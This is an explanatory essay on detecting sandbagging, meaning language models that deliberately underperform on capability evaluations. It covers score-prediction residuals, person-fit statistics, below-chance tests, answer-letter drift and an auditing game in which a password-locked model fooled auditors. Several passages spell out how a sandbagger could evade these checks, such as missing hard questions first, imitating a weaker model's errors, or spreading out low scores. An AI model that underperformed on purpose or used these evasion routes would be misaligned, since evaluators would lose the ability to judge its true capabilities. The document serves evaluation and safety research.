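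The comparison with people assumes that someone who can define a concept can also use it, but plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and fail to find one. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the result suggests that testing whether a model can define a concept is a poor substitute for testing whether it can use it. A tester who wants to know whether a model could apply several ideas together should first check that it can apply each of them alone.

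### Adding documents and tools

Documents that a model reads can supply a part it lacks, including one that data filtering removed. What the model can do then depends less on what it already knows and more on how well it can combine what it reads.

That ability varies greatly between tasks. In the post from January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of a prize's winners by year, so each hop only required it to find a matching entry. When the tables and the question were repeated, it correctly answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions, still without written reasoning.

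*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a much worse result. With the relevant facts in the prompt, models answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8 per cent of cases, and in 88.9 per cent of those they still got the main question wrong. Between 15 and 44 per cent of the cases that passed a single check on the sub-questions failed a further check that the model knew the underlying facts reliably, so a single check can easily overstate what a model knows.

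Models that search for their own documents can fail to find the evidence or fail to use it. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examined systems that answer scientific questions by retrieving documents in several rounds. GPT-5 tended to miss the evidence altogether, while Mistral's model was good at finding it but often failed to use it. A tester can't tell from a wrong answer alone which failure occurred, but can find out by checking a record of what the system retrieved.

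### When do the parts support a lower bound?

A lower bound on capabilities should specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model and a person working together. If a model reliably gives two facts that together imply a third, a person who can make the inference can use the model to get the third fact. This is true even if the model always fails when asked for that fact directly, whether because of unlearning, sandbagging or a limit on silent reasoning. In the family example, anyone who learns the names of Camila's husband and Wyatt's father can infer the answer.

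The inference gives a firm bound when the rule has no exceptions and the person knows which facts to ask for. The bound is much weaker in cases like the Toronto building, where the facts make the answer plausible but don't prove it, and where the evaluator knew the answer in advance.

To bound what the model can do alone, testers need evidence that it can combine the parts under the conditions in question. They can get this from harmless tasks with the same number of steps and the same access to written reasoning, documents and tools. Suppose a model gets each of four steps right 95 per cent of the time, and that errors are independent. It will then get all four right about 81 per cent of the time. If it also fails to combine parts it knows in 30 per cent of comparable harmless tasks, its expected success rate on the whole task is about 57 per cent.

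This is only an estimate, because the target may be harder to plan than the harmless tasks. Repeated attempts can raise the figure if the user can recognise a right answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models that had answered both parts of a two-hop question correctly still missed the combined question in up to 18 per cent of cases. It also describes a useful check, which is to ask for the first answer, insert it into the second question, and then present both answers with the original question. If a model succeeds only with this help, the result is a lower bound on what it can do for a user who can break the problem down, but not on what it can do alone.

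Knowing all the parts of a practical skill usually doesn't guarantee having the skill. Someone might know every ingredient and technique in a recipe and still burn the dinner. Knowledge of the parts therefore makes it more likely that a model has the skill, but doesn't prove it. However, if the model combines parts successfully in 70 per cent of comparable harmless tasks and almost never in the sensitive one, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference well.

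## How well do a model's other scores predict the one in doubt?

Testers can notice a gap in a model's abilities only if they know roughly what score to expect. Scores on different benchmarks are correlated strongly enough that researchers can predict most of a model's scores from a few others, with a typical error of about five points. A tester can then compare the score in doubt with the prediction.

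### Why do scores rise and fall together?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 would mean that two scores rise exactly in step. They looked for the same pattern in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests, and found it. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation in their data was 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, which measures how much the models' scores differ. In people, a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. (Some later papers give 85 per cent for language models, a figure that seems to come from an earlier analysis by Ilić alone.)

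Scores on different tasks are correlated partly because of model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that tended to rise with a model's number of parameters. Kearns concludes that this factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. That seems too strong, because controlling for size only lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

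Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which models' scores on different benchmarks would be correlated. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a strong model's low score on one subject would be puzzling only in the deep world, because in the contingent world the developer may just not have worked on that subject.

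### Filling in a missing score

Suppose three models have taken three benchmarks, and one score is missing.

| | Optics | Clouds | Rainbows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 60 | 90 | ? |

Model B's scores are twice Model A's, and Model C's known scores are three times Model A's, so the missing score should be 30. The table has rank 1 because each score is the product of one number for the model (1, 2 or 3) and one for the benchmark (20, 30 or 10). In a table of rank 2, every model and benchmark has two numbers, and each score is the sum of two products. The second number might describe whether a model is better at coding or at mathematics. Real scores contain noise and never fit exactly, so researchers call a table low-rank if a few numbers per model reproduce it approximately.

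In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found such a table for 77 models on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variance. Three components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. They interpret the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within a family of similarly trained models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

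They then used the components to predict performance on more complicated tasks:

log(*E* / (1 − *E*)) ≈ β · *S* + α

Here *E* is a model's error rate on the new task, *S* is its list of component scores, and β and α are constants fitted to other models. A fit using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions. These relationships are called observational scaling laws because they come from existing models, without training new ones.

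That method needs a nearly complete table, but most public tables have many gaps because nobody runs every benchmark on every model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3 per cent. They built a program called BenchPress to predict the rest.

When known scores were hidden and then estimated, the error was lowest with two factors. Two factors also explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in every complete smaller table that could be extracted. This is weaker evidence, because one of those tables had only six models and another only seven, which leaves little for a third factor to explain. Scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with the first factor, which roughly ranks models by general strength. The second separates coding and work with long documents from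 web search and competition mathematics. Other studies have found one factor or three, which the *ADELE technical blog* links to their choice of models and tests, so two is not a general result.

### How BenchPress makes a prediction

BenchPress uses logit-space matrix completion, which means that it converts the scores to a different scale and then fills the gaps in the table.

1. It replaces each percentage *s* with its logit, log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the ends of the scale, where a few points make more difference. Going from 50 to 55 per cent adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 90 to 95 per cent, which halves the errors, adds 0.75.
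2. It standardises each benchmark, so that 0 is the average of the known scores and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above it.
3. It starts from the model's average standing on the benchmarks it has taken.
4. It adds a correction, which is the sum of two products, as in the rank-2 table above.
5. It reverses the first two steps to get back to a percentage.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to this formula:

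*x* = *m* + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂

where *x* is the predicted standing, *m* is the model's average standing, *u*₁ and *u*₂ belong to the model, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ belong to the benchmark. To find these numbers, BenchPress holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and works out which model numbers best fit the known scores. It then holds the models' numbers fixed and does the same for the benchmarks, and goes on alternating. A penalty on large numbers discourages it from fitting noise.

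Suppose a model is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Its two numbers are 0.5 and 0.2, and the rainbow benchmark's are 0.3 and 0.25. The correction is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the predicted standing is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If the benchmark's logits have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted logit is 1.2, which corresponds to a score of 77 per cent.

### How accurate are the predictions?

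Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, and BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Predicting each benchmark's average would have given a median error of about 10 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.4 points.

The researchers also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict all the others. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which together cover science, general knowledge, programming and abstract puzzles. With these, the median error was 3.93 points. This understates the error, because it counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and because the researchers chose and tested the five on the same table.

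A tester usually wants predictions for a new model. For each of 27 models, the researchers used only data from models released earlier, revealed a few of the model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures again count revealed scores as perfect predictions, which lowers the median error most when ten are revealed. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, its median error of 0.5 points is close to the smallest error BenchPress made on the other 11. The figure for five revealed scores is less distorted, since most of the models had 30 or more known scores.

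### From a prediction to an alarm

To check for concealment, a tester predicts the score in doubt from the model's other scores, runs the benchmark, and subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. The difference is called the residual. A large negative residual means the model did much worse than predicted.

BenchPress gives each prediction an interval that should contain the real score 90 per cent of the time. It first estimates how risky the prediction is from how much other prediction methods disagree and how much relevant data the table contains. It then scales the interval to a width that would have contained 90 per cent of the scores in a separate set of hidden cells. The resulting intervals are about 27 points wide, or 13.5 on either side of the prediction.

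The prediction for the rainbow benchmark was 77 per cent, so an interval of that width runs from 63.5 to 90.5. A score of 70 (a residual of −7) falls inside the interval and is unremarkable, while a score of 55 (−22) falls outside it and is worth investigating. The 25 per cent in the original example has a residual of −52, far too large to explain as ordinary prediction error.

The method's median error is 4.6 points, so half of its errors are larger than that even if no model is hiding anything. Flagging every score more than 4.6 points below its prediction would therefore cause many false alarms. The table shows what different thresholds would do, assuming that predictions are too high as often as they are too low.

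| Alarm if the score is below the prediction by more than | Ordinary scores that set it off | False alarms in 40 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 points (median error) | 25% | 10 |
| 9.8 points (80% interval) | 10% | 4 |
| 13.5 points (90% interval) | 5% | 2 |
| 17.7 points (95% interval) | 2.5% | 1 |

Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 tests, a model deliberately scores so far below its ability that any of these thresholds would flag it. Using the median as the threshold would also flag about 238 of the other 950 tests, so only 17 per cent of the flagged results would be real cases. Using the 90 per cent interval would wrongly flag about 48, so roughly half of the flagged results would be real. That is accurate enough to decide which results to investigate, but not to accuse a model of sandbagging.

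A higher threshold also misses more underperformance. A model that scores 13.5 points below its ability would set off the 90 per cent alarm only about half the time, and a smaller drop may be enough to avoid concern. If a developer treats 75 per cent as a sign of danger, a model that could score 77 can get under that limit by scoring 70, which wouldn't look unusual. The residual test is therefore much better at catching a model that drops to the level of guessing than one that scores just below the limit.

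Better data can narrow the intervals. For the 20% of predictions that BenchPress rates most reliable, the median error is only 1.83 points. Some of the remaining error comes from how the public scores were collected, since different testing software can move a score by more than five points. A tester who ran every benchmark under the same conditions could avoid this source of error.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often private, so few models have taken them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many other models' scores on a benchmark were available for making a prediction. With twenty models, the 80 per cent interval for the predicted score was 23 points wide, and with five it was 32. A developer with a new, secret test and scores from a few older models could therefore detect only a very large gap between a model's predicted and actual scores.

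### What if the other scores are misleading?

The prediction assumes that the reference models, whose scores it learns from, don't have scores that understate the same ability. Suppose every reference model scores 30 points below its real ability on a biology test because it refuses many of the questions. BenchPress's predictions for that test would then be too low. A new model that refused as often would have a residual near zero, while one that answered everything would score well above its prediction.

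If one company's models all held back on the same group of benchmarks, a method with two factors might capture that concealment in the second factor as if it were an ordinary trait, and so predict low scores for the company's next model. One can guard against this by leaving the company's other models out of the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos did so, the predictions did not become clearly worse, so the precaution should do little harm to accuracy.

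If the model being tested also underperforms on optics and clouds, the prediction for rainbows falls too, and the residual shrinks. Predicting from the model's size or training computation avoids this, because the model can't change either by answering badly, but the predictions are less accurate. Kearns hid each group of reasoning tasks in turn and predicted the top fifth of scores on it from the rest. The average squared error, on a logit-like scale, was 3.56 using size alone and 1.47 using the components from observational scaling laws. Kearns's method, which combines size with estimated capabilities, had an error of 1.16, though the improvement over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant.

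Other scores can also be too high. Questions that leaked into the training text can inflate a model's scores on popular benchmarks, which raises the prediction for everything else. A private test whose questions have never leaked would then produce a low residual, even though its score was the only accurate one. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often private, so the low residual could easily be mistaken for sandbagging.

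### When a low score has an innocent cause

A prediction from shared factors is useful only if the target depends on those factors. General strength may help a lot in predicting whether a model can solve an unfamiliar physics problem, but less in predicting whether it has learned an obscure fact that appears in a few documents. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a safety suite was the hardest benchmark to predict from any single other one. Its closest match was a programming test, with a correlation of 0.62, while the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match.

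Some of those close matches are accidental. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. All five were leading models, and the stronger ones overall tended to do better on both. With so few models, almost any two benchmarks will appear to be related.

These predictions also depend less on related knowledge than one might assume. When the researchers hid every other benchmark in the target's category, such as mathematics, they detected no change in accuracy. Accuracy did fall when they hid the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the target, whatever their subject. So a prediction of 77 per cent on rainbows mostly means that models of this general strength tend to get about 77 per cent, and it is little evidence that this particular model has learned the optics. A tester who wants to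 use knowledge of optics as evidence has to test the model on optics directly and check that those scores improve the prediction.

A developer's priorities can produce the same gap between a model's predicted and actual scores as concealment. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and a much smaller second one was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 was at the other end. The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding, and Epoch AI takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

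Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude models did better on software engineering and worse on mathematics relative to their overall index, though the mathematics gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A tester who compared the earlier models' mathematics scores with the index might have suspected them of hiding ability, but Anthropic had probably just put more work into coding.

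A second factor can account for some of these differences, including in at least one sensitive subject, computer security. The CyberGym security test is among the five benchmarks at one extreme of BenchPress's second factor, so a prediction of its score from general strength alone would be too high for some models and too low for others. But two factors can't account for every decision a developer makes. If a developer has filtered virology out of the training text, the model will score far below the prediction on virology because it lacks the knowledge.

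The pattern of residuals across subjects may help distinguish between these causes, though the size of a single residual doesn't. If a model does worse than predicted throughout biology, its training probably included less biology. If it does as well as predicted on genetics and cell biology but falls 40 points short on virology, filtering, unlearning, refusals and sandbagging become more plausible. A tester can count the refusals, ask the developer about the training data, and look at which questions the model missed.

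### Do developers run this test?

Published examples are hard to find. No 2026 system card (the report a developer issues with a new model) seems to compare the model's scores on dangerous capabilities with the scores its general capability would predict, though developers may make the comparison privately.

The materials for predicting dangerous-capability scores already exist. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark in its index, which gives the expected score for a model at any level of general capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview refers to the company's own version of the index. Fitting such curves to dangerous-capability tests would at least show whether a result was unusual, though the prediction would rest on one factor and have all the problems that Claude's mathematics scores illustrate.

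According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's checks, the company instead used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade 1,000 evaluation transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 403 came from the final model on non-biological tasks. The other 597 came from a "helpful-only" version on biological tasks, where the ordinary model is more likely to refuse.

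Reading transcripts can reveal why a score is low, which a residual can't. But if a model picks the wrong letter on a multiple-choice test without writing out any reasoning, the transcript shows almost no sign of a problem, while the score still falls below the prediction. The two checks miss different things, and a developer that has already run the benchmarks could add the residual test with very little extra work.

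## Can the pattern of right and wrong answers show that a model is holding back?

Two models can both score six out of ten on a test with five easy questions and five hard ones, but get different questions right. A model that gets all the easy questions and one hard one right has an unsurprising pattern of answers. Getting four hard questions but only two easy ones right is unusual, and a tester who only compares total scores with predictions would miss it.

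### Which mistakes are surprising?

Whether a mistake is surprising depends on how hard the question is and how able the model is. Item response theory estimates both from many test-takers' answers to the same questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who apply it to safety benchmarks, use the two-parameter version, in which the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

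Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. The discrimination determines how fast the probability changes as ability moves away from difficulty. With an ability one unit above the difficulty, the probability is 73 per cent if *a* is 1 and 88 per cent if *a* is 2. When the test-takers are language models, *b* measures how hard a question is for models, which may not match how hard it is for people.

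A person-fit statistic measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Psychologists use such statistics to look for cheating and carelessness in tests that people take. One of the most popular is *l_z*, which Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern:

*l* = Σ [*X*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ + (1 − *X*ᵢ) log(1 − *P*ᵢ)]

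*X*ᵢ is 1 if the answer to question *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. Subtracting the expected value of *l* and dividing by its standard deviation gives

*l_z* = Σ (*X*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ / √(Σ *w*ᵢ² *P*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ)), where *w*ᵢ = log(*P*ᵢ / (1 − *P*ᵢ))

A value near zero is ordinary, and a large negative value means that the pattern is improbable.

Suppose all ten questions in the example discriminate equally well. A model's estimated ability then depends only on its total score, so any model with six right answers gets the same estimate. If a model with that ability has a 90 per cent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30 per cent chance of answering each hard one correctly, its expected score is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, which matches its actual score.

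The weight *w* is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197 for an easy question and log(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.847 for a hard one. The bottom of the fraction is √(5 × 2.197² × 0.09 + 5 × 0.847² × 0.21) = 1.711. For five easy answers and one hard one,

*l_z* = [(5 − 4.5) × 2.197 + (1 − 1.5) × (−0.847)] / 1.711 ≈ +0.89

and for two easy answers and four hard ones,

*l_z* = [(2 − 4.5) × 2.197 + (4 − 1.5) × (−0.847)] / 1.711 ≈ −4.45

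| Easy questions right | Hard questions right | *l_z* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +0.89 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 4 | −4.45 |

An honest model with these chances would get −4.45 or lower about once in 2,100 tests. People who use *l_z* have often assumed that it follows a normal distribution, but that is badly wrong for a test of only ten questions. Under a normal distribution, a value this low would occur less than once in 200,000 tests.

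Sinharay describes another problem, which affects even long tests. Testers don't know a test-taker's real ability, so they estimate it from the same answers they are checking. The estimate partly fits the unusual answers, so *l_z* varies less than a standard normal variable, and the usual cut-offs flag too few people. A standard correction hardly changes the example above but would matter more on a test of mostly easy questions.

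Suppose a stronger model would get 98 per cent of the easy questions and 70 per cent of the hard ones right, but deliberately answers a random 40 per cent of all the questions wrong. Its success rates fall to 59 and 42 per cent. An honest model with the same total score would get about 82 per cent of the easy questions and 18 per cent of the hard ones right, so the sandbagger misses too many easy questions for its score and gets too many hard ones right. Its average *l_z* would be about −2 on ten questions and about −6 on a hundred, so a longer test makes this kind of sandbagging much easier to detect.

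A more careful sandbagger would deliberately miss the hard questions first. If it got 82 per cent of the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones right, person-fit couldn't distinguish it from an honest, weaker model, however long the test was.

A low *l_z* also doesn't show why a pattern of answers is improbable. A tester could mix questions about rainbows with questions about optics, so that person-fit would compare related knowledge question by question. A model that answered hard optics questions correctly but failed easy rainbow ones would get a very low *l_z*, whether it was holding back or its developer had filtered rainbows out of its training text.

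### Person-fit has caught false caution, not hidden knowledge

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied person-fit analysis to language models. They collected 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and counted the safe response as the right answer. On most of the benchmarks, the safe response is to refuse a harmful request, so a model's "ability" is mostly how strictly it refuses, and a "difficult" item is a harmful request that most models agree to.

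The researchers produced sandbagging by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than they normally were. In uniform sandbagging, the instruction applied to every request. In targeted sandbagging, it applied only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, and in triggered sandbagging, only to requests that contained a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold for flagging a model at an *l_z* of −0.87, which also flagged 10 per cent of 171 ordinary models.

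| Kind of sandbagging | Runs that person-fit flagged |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Uniform sandbagging mostly goes undetected because a model that becomes more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary strict model. Of the 11 uniform runs that person-fit flagged, seven came from one of the three wordings of the instruction.

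A second check covers this gap by comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Uniform sandbagging raised the median estimate by 1.69 units, while the selective kinds raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. This check detected 84 per cent of the uniform runs, and the two checks together detected 94 to 97 per cent of the runs of each kind.

These are good results for a method that needs only the model's answers, but the ability check also needs a trustworthy record of the model's past behaviour. A new model has no such record, and the record would be misleading if the model had sandbagged from its first test. The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is for person-fit alone, and using a second alarm as well can only add to it. Even at 10 per cent, false alarms would outnumber real cases if only one model in 20 sandbagged.

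It is also unclear whether the results would carry over from refusal to knowledge. A model can refuse almost any request it recognises as harmful, so it can raise its refusal score whenever it has a reason to. It can't raise its knowledge score this way. To hide knowledge, it has to lower its score by choosing which questions to get wrong and giving wrong answers to them. No published study seems to have tested person-fit on models that hide knowledge.

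In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) laid the groundwork for one by fitting the two-parameter model to 1,000 open-weight models' answers on MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When they split the models into two random halves, the estimates of question difficulty from each half had a correlation of 0.992. The models were less varied than their number suggests, since they came from only 50 combinations of family and size.

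A person-fit test on MMLU would also need to avoid flagging honest models that are better at some subjects than others. Paquin and Jain estimate a correlation of 0.965 between models' ability in science and mathematics and their ability in the other subjects. A single ability score therefore describes most models fairly well, though a tester could estimate the two abilities separately to be safe.

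### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have another way to detect people who feign impairment. Suppose someone claims an injury has destroyed their memory. A psychologist shows them 100 pictures, then later shows each one beside a new picture and asks which they saw before. A person with no memory of the pictures would get about 50 right by guessing. They would get 35 or fewer only about once in 570 tests, so someone who scores that low probably remembers the pictures and is deliberately choosing the wrong ones.

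*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this method to language models. If a model scored far below chance on questions about rainbows, the tester would have a lower bound on what the model knows about them.

However, few people who feign impairment score below chance, so psychologists combine several tests and also use other cut-offs. The method works less well when each question has more options, because a guesser's score is already close to zero. A model that guesses on 20 four-choice questions has a 0.3 per cent chance of getting them all wrong. With ten choices, the test would need 55 questions for an all-wrong result to be as unlikely.

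A model can also score below chance without knowing the subject. On WMDP's biology questions, the longest answer is right 46 per cent of the time, so each of the other three is right only 18 per cent of the time on average. A model that always picked the shortest answer would probably score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A tester should check for shortcuts like this before treating a very low score as proof of knowledge.

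Cacioli tested three small models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on ten-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The models had to reply with a single letter. When Cacioli told them to underperform deliberately, no model scored below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction. They gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89 per cent of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama 3 8B followed the instruction, but it answered E or F 58 per cent of the time, regardless of the question. This raised its accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E by 33 percentage points over its honest performance.

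When Cacioli instead asked the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell from 55 to 2.4 per cent, and Phi also scored below chance in every subject. Both models could avoid right answers, but they didn't when given only a general instruction to do badly. Llama didn't score below chance even with the more specific instruction.

### Drifting towards one letter

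In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether Llama's preference for E came from the way the question writers had arranged the options, by repeating the experiment with the options reordered so that each letter stood for a different answer. Llama chose E 51 per cent of the time with the original order and 50 per cent with the new one. With the new order, it got 72 per cent of the questions right when the right answer was at E and 4 per cent when it was at A. Its honest score was 38 per cent overall.

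Cacioli measures this drift with normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log 10

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at each of the ten letters. The result is 1 if the model uses every letter equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 when it was answering honestly to 0.68 when it was sandbagging. Qwen, which again ignored the instruction, stayed at 0.97.

The drift is clear over the whole test but hard to see on single questions. After the options moved, only 37 per cent of Llama's answers kept the same letter, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of simple position-following. The size of the effect also varied between studies. In the first study, with the same model and questions, Llama chose E 32 per cent of the time.

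If half of a model's answers fall on one letter, its low score isn't good evidence that it doesn't know the material. But the pattern doesn't prove sandbagging, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause it. A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), tested two Llama models on prompts with no question at all. When asked only for a letter, each model gave the same letter every time. When asked a nonsense question with real options, the models spread their answers fairly evenly, so confusion alone doesn't seem to make them favor one letter.

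The third study also found that a model can favour one letter while its accuracy still depends on how hard the questions are. When Cacioli told the two models to sandbag, one chose a single letter for 50 per cent of its answers and the other did so for 64 per cent. Both were still more likely to get a question right if they had found it easy when answering honestly. Checks on the letters and checks on the difficulty of the mistakes can therefore disagree, so a tester should run both.

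The most elaborate instruction produced the least skilful sandbagging. Cacioli told the models to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. One model answered "I" to 99.9 per cent of the questions and the other to 87.4 per cent. Small models are bad at two-step tasks like this without written reasoning. Larger models do better, so testers shouldn't expect them to reveal their sandbagging in the same way.

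### Aiming for a lower score

A model that could choose its score would defeat most of these checks. According to Cacioli, van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities without losing general performance, and that a model or its operators could control its scores almost completely. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work as evidence that models can match the performance of weaker systems.

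To imitate a weaker model convincingly, a sandbagger has to miss the questions that the weaker model would miss. The wording of a question gives only limited help in predicting which ones those are. Paquin and Jain found that a program using the question and its options could account for only about 13 per cent of the variance in difficulty. Their program was small, though, and a sandbagging model could also use its own uncertainty, deliberately missing the questions it found hardest.

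Asking a model to imitate someone weaker often has little effect on its accuracy. When Li, Chen and colleagues told six OpenAI models to answer as weak students, accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points on any of four exams, and it sometimes rose. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical licensing exam rose from 95.2 to 96.0 per cent.

More elaborate simulations can do better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used language models to simulate groups of school students with different levels of skill. The simulations predicted the difficulty of mathematics questions quite well, with correlations of up to 0.75 to 0.82 depending on the grade. But the simulated students didn't reliably choose the same wrong answers as real ones. If models that imitate weaker models have the same flaw, a tester could look for imitation by comparing a suspected model's wrong answers with those of real weaker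 models. This would fail if the suspected model had learned from the weaker models' actual answers.

The order of a model's scores may show that it is deliberately keeping its total below a limit. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that takes 50 tests, each scored from 0 to 90 for dangerousness. The evaluators withdraw the agent if its running total reaches a limit; otherwise, it can act freely for some time after the tests. When the limit is generous, the agent's best strategy is to take its most dangerous action for the first few tests and then switch to safer ones, whereas an agent without dangerous abilities would score low from the start.

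The researchers distinguish the two by computing a likelihood ratio,

*f*₁(*r*) / *f*₀(*r*)

where *r* is the sequence of scores, *f*₁(*r*) is its probability if the agent is incapable, and *f*₀(*r*) is its probability if the agent is sandbagging. With a limit of 500 points, the ratio separated the two almost perfectly. With a limit of 100, it became almost useless once the agent could expect 100 free steps after the tests, because the agent then behaved harmlessly from the beginning.

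The test fails under strict limits, which a safety institute would presumably want. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is. Their results also come only from simulations in which the tester knows exactly how a sandbagger would behave. A real model might anticipate the test and spread out its low scores.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran the most realistic trial of these ideas, a game at the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, including two password-locked models that sandbagged, and a blue team had to find the sandbaggers. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, computer security and tic-tac-toe.

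The red team also gave some models odd habits to mislead the blue team, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew was honest, but not with the other four.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They gave each model an overall probability of sandbagging. This counted as correct if it was at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger or at most 50 per cent for an honest model.

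| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model that looked larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Even these results overstate how well they did. In phase one they were right about Oak, but they were most suspicious of its reasoning score, although it was sandbagging only on computer security. In phase two they gave Oak and Maple the same probability, 49 per cent, which happened to be correct for Maple and wrong for Oak. The researchers think the blue team probably exaggerated some of their probabilities to meet the winning thresholds.

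Cedar was the red team's greatest success. Without its password, this 70-billion-parameter model imitated the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it correctly answered 11 with the password. Without the password, it numbered the lines of its list and answered 8, which looks like an ordinary careless mistake. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

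Black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, had worked better in an easier practice game. Reading transcripts had exposed one of the two sandbaggers, with no false accusations. That sandbagger had learned from examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Cedar imitated a real weaker model, so its mistakes were the kind an honest model makes.

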